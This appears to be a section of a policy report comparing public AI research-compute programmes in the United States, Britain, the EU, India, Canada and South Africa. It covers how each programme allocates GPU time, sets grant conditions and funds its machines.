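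Wider access to compute could also help people do dangerous work. For small jobs, a public scheme adds little risk. Maiwald and colleagues spent at most about $80 on computing to restore a protein model's skill with viral proteins, and anyone who wanted to do that secretly could rent the chips without telling a government agency why. Larger grants could add more risk, because they could enable projects that few researchers could otherwise afford. Two million GPU-hours, for example, would cost about $4 million to rent. However, the scheme's operator knows who the researchers are and can stop their work, and some of them will use the compute to study how to make models safer.

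### Conditions on a grant

Garrido-Merchán argues that when researchers train a model on pooled compute and keep its weights private, they share the effort but not the power. This is a good reason to require open results, at least from the largest grants. The public has paid for the work, and if a team publishes a model that took a million GPU-hours to train, others can study it without using a million more.

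A strict rule would cause trouble in some fields. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a model trained on them might reveal some of their contents. A start-up might not apply if it had to give its product away. In biology, openness can conflict with safety, which is why Maiwald and colleagues kept their weights and viral data private. A more workable rule would make publication the default and let teams ask for an exception when they apply, before they have a finished model to protect. For work that stays private, the operator could still require a paper describing the methods and the compute used.

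The *AI+MPS* report notes that academic software and models often stop working, or disappear, when the people who made them change jobs. A grant that requires open results should therefore also pay someone to maintain them.

Safety checks would have to be quick for most projects, or they would add to the delays that Zachariadis and colleagues describe. The size of a request is a poor guide to its danger, as Maiwald and colleagues' $80 experiment shows. It would make more sense to ask every applicant a few questions about their project's subject and send only worrying answers, such as plans to train on viral data or build hacking tools, to a specialist. Teams that want to publish a powerful model's weights should have to test a maliciously altered version first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

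An operator can easily see how many hours a team has used, but not whether the team is doing what it promised. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists verifying this as an unsolved research question. Inspecting everyone's code and data would be slow and expose confidential work. For now, operators mostly have to rely on knowing their users, making spot checks and threatening to refuse them more time.

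## National research-compute programmes

Britain and the European Union buy supercomputers and share out time on them. The United States gives researchers time on machines that universities already run, and India pays part of the bill when people rent chips from private companies. These choices affect who owns the hardware, who can use it and how easily the programme could end.

### NAIRR's borrowed machines

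The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The federal task force that planned it recommended in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress didn't provide the money. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started a pilot with existing resources. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 private partners joined it, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

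NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. Universities and federal laboratories run the machines, and NAIRR gets a part of their time. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of slides for applicants, list the most modern chips:

| Machine | Operator | H100-class chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
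| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
| Total | | 1,360 |

The slides also list about 900 A100s and several hundred older chips. If NAIRR had all the H100-class chips to itself and kept them busy 90 per cent of the time, they would supply 10.7 million GPU-hours a year, or about 12,000 for each of 900 teams. The real figures must be lower, because other research programmes use the same machines.

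On paper, the pilot started out much larger. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first machines were equivalent to 5,000 H100s. But 87.5 per cent of that was Summit, an old government supercomputer due to retire in October 2024, and the rest came to only about 625 H100s. Summit was also little use to small teams, because applicants needed a project big enough to fill at least a fifth of it.

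CSET also added up the computing time that NAIRR had granted to AI projects by mid-2024. If the chips had run perfectly, the many projects sharing that time could together have performed 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of what DeepSeek needed to pre-train V4-Pro.

The private partners provide chips, software and access to their models. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* announces a gift of one million H100-hours, equivalent to 114 chips running for a year and worth about $2 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic and OpenAI offer access to their hosted models.

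Companies can also stop contributing. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". A researcher who had planned a year's work around one of these services would have had to find an alternative.

### Applying for time

There are four kinds of NAIRR allocation:

| Type | Purpose | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Most research projects | A proposal of about three pages, and up to 12 months to use the time |
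| Classroom | University courses and short training | A similar proposal, with teaching staff as the students' main technical support |
| Start-up project | Trying out a machine before a larger request | One machine for up to three months, with a decision within two weeks |
| Deep partnership | Joint work with a company | Each partner sets its own terms and deadlines |

NAIRR is free to use. Users must work in the United States, usually at a university or non-profit organisation, though some companies may qualify. Only a few of the machines are restricted to American citizens. Projects must involve AI, and teams must make their results public, so NAIRR already imposes the kind of condition that Garrido-Merchán's argument supports.

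At least two reviewers read each research proposal, in rounds held about once a month. A committee with a member from every organisation that lends resources then matches successful proposals to machines. It may give a team less computing time than requested, or a different machine. Teams receive a decision within three months, and successful teams then wait one to three weeks for an account.

Companies sit on the committee, so they can see what researchers are planning. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the private partners. That seems sensible for a team that wants to look for faults in a partner's products, although the team would give up the partners' donated services.

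The classroom allocations can be cheap. In an example from the slides, 150 students each use a large GPU for ten hours a week during a two-week final project. That takes 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Training Pythia-1B on four A100s would use more than half as many GPU-hours.

### What the $35 million pays for

On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an award of $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the operations centre will coordinate the organisations that lend machines, build a single website for finding and requesting them, train and support users, and gradually take over running the pilot.

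NSF wrote in its call for proposals that the centre would "NOT be funded to acquire or operate the physical hardware" that researchers use, apart from small supporting systems, so the award doesn't add a national supercomputer. The centre also can't use the money for its own research or to run competitions for new machines. NSF will review the centre's work after two years and may renew the award for another five.

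The award comes to $7 million a year, which would have rented about 400 chips for the five years at $2 per chip per hour. The task force's plan averages $433 million a year, about 60 times as much, but it included hardware, which NSF pays for through separate grants. For example, Texas leads a large new NSF computing facility that NAIRR's users will share.

Coordination is worth paying for, since five operators run the machines in the table and a team that has never used a supercomputer needs someone to ask for help. But it can't relieve a shortage of chips, and a better website might lengthen the queue by bringing in more applicants.

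Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reported that NAIRR, whose pilot was supposed to end in January 2026, was becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. This was NSF's own decision. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none in June 2026. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the bill as having passed the full committee, and Congress doesn't appear to have enacted it since. An earlier version passed the committee in 2024 but lapsed.

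Without a law, NAIRR depends on NSF's priorities and yearly budget. NSF has changed its priorities abruptly before. From April 2025 it cancelled many grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes, Government Executive reported.

### Nine hundred teams

Use of NAIRR has grown quickly, from more than 400 research teams and educators after 18 months to about 900 after two and a half years. NSF itself counted "over 800 research projects", probably because it left out some of the teaching.

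NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the work. One team trained a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, using 134 million pictures with descriptions. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into adding malicious code to programs that otherwise looked normal. A group at Cornell built a simulated world in which models try to untie knots, and found that they did well on simple knots but worse on harder ones.

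Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric may help the most people. It runs large open models on the DeltaAI machine and lets researchers elsewhere examine the models' internal calculations. If many people can study one running copy, the same chips can support much more research.

NSF chose these examples itself, and an agency naturally picks its successes. It writes that access made possible research that "would otherwise have been difficult or impossible" for many teams. That may well be true, but NSF doesn't compare them with teams that applied and were turned down. It also hasn't shown how much of the computing time went to useful work.

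### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025, and the government pays for its computers. Its main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which belong to the same generation as the H100. That is four times the number of such chips on NAIRR's list, in a country with a fifth of the population. (American researchers can also apply for time on other federal supercomputers.)

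Cambridge had a smaller machine, Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Dawn supported more than 350 research projects free of charge, including studies of cancer vaccines, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Zenith replaced it in October 2026. The government spent £36 million to increase Cambridge's computing power sixfold (insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026)). Each Zenith server has eight AMD chips with 288 gibibytes of memory apiece, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The total of almost 2.5 terabytes is enough to hold Kimi K3 on a single server.

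The UK government expects to have invested about £350 million in the Bristol and Cambridge machines by 2030, according to its guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. It has promised an extra £1 billion to make AIRR at least 20 times larger by then, and in July 2026 it was seeking a site for another supercomputer (DSIT's *Expression of Interest*). Such promises can change with the government. In August 2024 a newly elected government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had planned for AIRR, then announced the twentyfold expansion five months later.

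If the world's AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it will be about 390 times larger in 2030 than in 2025. Even with a twentyfold expansion, AIRR's share of it would fall to roughly a twentieth of what it was in 2025.

### Who gets time on Isambard-AI

AIRR has had a route for most sizes of project:

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours for each project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing their code | Up to 10,000 within three months |
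| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing a product | Up to 20,000 within three months |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Larger projects by researchers or companies | 50,000 to 150,000 within six months |
| AI open access call (closed in July 2026) | Projects in priority fields, such as medicine and fusion | 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government considers strategically important | Up to 1 million |

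A staff member reads each Gateway application and puts it in one of three tiers. Top-tier applications get computing time first, with priority for people who haven't used AIRR before, followed by some from the middle tier. If there isn't enough time for everyone in a tier, AIRR allocates it partly by lottery. UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply, according to its notice *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

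The open call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, nearly a fifth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year at 90 per cent use. Six projects of the largest size would have needed more than the total on offer. The *AI open access call* required applicants to review one another's proposals. Each applicant received up to five to score, and anyone who missed the deadline had their own proposal rejected. UKRI used separate pools of reviewers so that nobody could improve their own chances by marking down a competitor. It then sorted the proposals into tiers and used a partial lottery, as on the Gateway route.

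This eases the reviewing bottleneck that Zachariadis and colleagues described by moving the work from UKRI's staff to the applicants. Unsuccessful applicants get only comments on their proposals in return.

Academics and companies both get the compute free, but British subsidy law limits the share of a company's project costs that it can cover. For a small company doing industrial research, the limit is 70 per cent of the project's eligible costs. If its GPU-hours are worth £100,000, the project must have eligible costs of at least £143,000, and the company has to fund the other £43,000. For work closer to a finished product, the limit is 45 per cent, so the company would have to fund £122,000.

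Start-ups have asked for far more computing time than AIRR can give them. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's full capacity is about 43 million GPU-hours a year. Applicants may ask for more than they need when the time is free of charge, so the true shortage could be much smaller. The government doubled the start-ups' share in June 2026.

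AIRR is also trying out cloud credits. Under its *Cloud access call*, the Hartree Centre, a public laboratory, hands out the credits and provides software engineers for projects that need them. An engineer's help might be more useful to a biologist who has never used a GPU than a few thousand extra GPU hours.

### The European Union's factories and gigafactories

The EU had already been buying supercomputers through EuroHPC, which shares the cost with the countries that host them. Its AI Factories combine these machines with training, data and technical help. EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. The largest machine, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

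Small companies and start-ups can use an AI Factory for free. The entry route, Playground Access, offers up to 5,000 GPU-hours on a first-come, first-served basis, and a second route offers up to 50,000. Anyone who needs more has to go through expert review. Scientists use many of the same machines through EuroHPC's older calls for research projects.

The gigafactories would be far bigger. When the European Commission proposed them in 2025, it expected each to have about 100,000 advanced chips. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU leaders that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That is about €4.3 billion each. At the $32,000 price that Solaiman and colleagues gave for an H200 chip, 100,000 chips would cost $3.2 billion, so the budget is plausible but doesn't leave much for buildings, networks and power.

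Private companies are supposed to provide much of the money and run the sites. In 2025 the Commission received 76 proposals from groups in 16 countries, which together wanted to buy at least 3 million chips. The proposals show that companies would like to build subsidised data centres, but not whether European developers would fill them or what a university would have to pay for computing time.

### India's subsidised chips

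The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,370 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion). Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies rent chips through a government website, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill. Private cloud companies own the chips and compete to join the scheme.

The scheme began with a target of 10,000 GPUs and had signed up about 38,000 by the end of 2025. Users paid about 65 rupees (roughly $0.75) per GPU-hour on average. At that price, the 40-GPU-hour fine-tuning run on Olmo 3 would cost about $30, which many Indian research groups could probably afford, but a million GPU-hours would cost about $750,000.

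The government has also made very large grants to Indian companies that build language models. The start-up Sarvam AI received the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. If they ran throughout, that was almost 18 million GPU-hours, more than twice the total budget of Britain's open access call. Foreign models handle many Indian languages badly, so there is a reasonable case for such a project, but the same compute would have given 1,800 teams 10,000 GPU-hours each.

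As with vouchers, renting got the scheme going quickly, but India will own nothing when the subsidies stop.

### Canada's three-way split

Canada has for years shared computing power among researchers through a national platform coordinated by the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and hosted by several universities. For 2025–26, 702 projects applied. The Alliance could grant 84 per cent of the ordinary computing power they requested, but only 31 per cent of the GPU time (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

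The Alliance measures GPU time in units that allow for differences between chips, and counts an H100 as about 12 units. Its 19,475 available units were therefore equivalent to roughly 1,600 H100s, and it would have needed around three times as many to meet every request in full. Some applicants may have padded their requests, as in Britain, but they presumably did the same when requesting ordinary processors, and they got most of what they asked for there.

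In December 2024 the Canadian government announced a separate "sovereign compute" strategy worth C$2 billion. Up to C$1 billion was for public machines, including a new supercomputer for researchers and companies. Up to C$700 million would help companies build data centres in Canada, and up to C$300 million would help smaller firms pay for compute. The 2025 budget added about C$926 million for large public AI infrastructure, though the government had already set aside much of this money.

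### Secondhand racks in southern Africa

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, in Cape Town, lets the country's university researchers use its machines for free. Lengau, the supercomputer it launched in 2016, consists almost entirely of ordinary processors. The centre later added a small group of servers with 30 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which date from 2017. These chips have at most 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 960 gigabytes in total, which isn't enough to hold Kimi K3's weights. The San Diego centre alone gives NAIRR's users time on a machine with 208 V100s.

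Most of South Africa's neighbours have less computing power. In 2013 the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now helps to run NAIRR, retired a supercomputer called Ranger and sent part of it to Cape Town. The South Africans rebuilt the racks as small clusters for universities in South Africa and elsewhere in southern Africa. Ranger had no GPUs, so the clusters were unsuited to training language models. But local staff could learn to run a cluster on them, and a country needs people with that skill before it can use a donated GPU.

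Retired A100 GPUs would be a more useful gift. American universities have started to replace theirs, and a few dozen would be enough to fine-tune and study small open models in local languages, though supplying the electricity might be harder than getting the GPUs.

### The sizes side by side

| Programme | Who owns the machines | Size | Money announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR (United States) | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | Up to 1,360 H100-class chips, shared with others, plus older ones | $35 million over five years, for coordination only |
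| AIRR (Britain) | Publicly funded, run by two universities | 5,448 GH200s, plus Zenith | About £350 million by 2030, and an extra £1 billion for expansion |
| AI Factories (EU) | EuroHPC and host countries | 19 sites, the largest with about 24,000 GH200s | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputers |
| Gigafactories (EU, planned) | Mostly private groups | Seven sites, perhaps 100,000 chips each | About €30 billion, public and private |
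| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | About 38,000 GPUs | About $1.2 billion, of which a little under half is for compute |
| Canada | Universities now, companies too in future | Equivalent to about 1,600 H100s for research in 2025–26 | C$2 billion, plus about C$926 million |
| Centre for High Performance Computing (South Africa) | The state | 30 V100s in its main machine | No comparable figure |
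| Anthropic, for comparison | Mostly other companies | No comparable figure | About $895 billion in future spending commitments |

Anthropic disclosed the $895 billion in a securities filing in November 2026, as Fortune reported, and most of it is for computing and infrastructure. The public programmes together total roughly 6 per cent of that sum. The gigafactories make up about two thirds of the public total, although part of their funding is private.

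The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic's commitments stretch over years and much of the compute will go to serving paying customers, which a research programme doesn't have to do. The gap matters little for the small jobs academics mostly run, but a great deal to a government that hopes to use one of these budgets to build a rival to the leading models.

### Research or national independence?

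NAIRR, Canada's existing platform and the South African centre mainly serve researchers. Most of their users are at universities, and NAIRR's users must make their results public. NAIRR applicants don't have to show that a project will strengthen American industry to get GPU time, although NAIRR's officials talk about national competitiveness and economic growth.

The gigafactories are industrial policy, meant to give European companies somewhere to train large models without relying on American data centres. Canada's C$700 million for private data centres has a similar aim.

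Britain uses one machine, Isambard-AI, to support both open research and domestic AI companies. A researcher studying model reliability can get 10,000 hours through the Gateway route. A start-up can get up to a million hours from the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies (University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*). The unit chooses companies partly for their "strategic relevance to UK capability". If it gave ten companies the maximum, they would use 10 million hours, almost a quarter of the machine's yearly output, compared with the 8 million hours for open research.

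The two aims have also become mixed within the research route. One of the three questions for Gateway applicants is how their project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or other policy priorities. A researcher studying why language models make certain mistakes can probably answer this, but a drug company will find it easier. The government has also reserved the right to pause access when the chips are needed for high-priority projects or "urgent national requirements".

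Researchers and start-ups can share a machine to good effect, since one large machine costs less per chip to run than two small ones and start-ups can use time that academics leave idle. But when the two groups want more time than is available, research may lose out, because a minister can point to a successful company more easily than to research that was never done. Fixing a share for research and publishing it in advance would at least make any change visible. The open call's budget did this for one round, but it doesn't guarantee a share in later rounds.

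### How well do the programmes work?

Most published results are counts of what a programme provided or supported, such as 900 teams, 350 projects or 38,000 chips. No independent evaluation of how NAIRR, AIRR or IndiaAI has affected research seems to have appeared. This is understandable for AIRR, which is still new, but NAIRR's pilot has been running for almost three years. The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's AI spending in May 2024, before the first AI Factories existed, and criticised the Commission for weak coordination and poor tracking of results.

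Comparing the later careers of successful and unsuccessful applicants wouldn't be enough to show whether the chips helped. Reviewers choose the proposals they think are best, so the successful applicants would probably have published more even without the chips.

Britain has, perhaps unintentionally, created a way to measure what difference an award of computing time makes. When UKRI draws lots among applications in the same tier, chance decides who gets the GPU-hours, so the winners and losers should otherwise be alike. After two years, UKRI could compare how many papers, working models and new grants each group had produced, though it would have to start tracking the applicants it turned down. One round might be too small to show a difference, but the Gateway route makes awards every fortnight, so the sample would grow.
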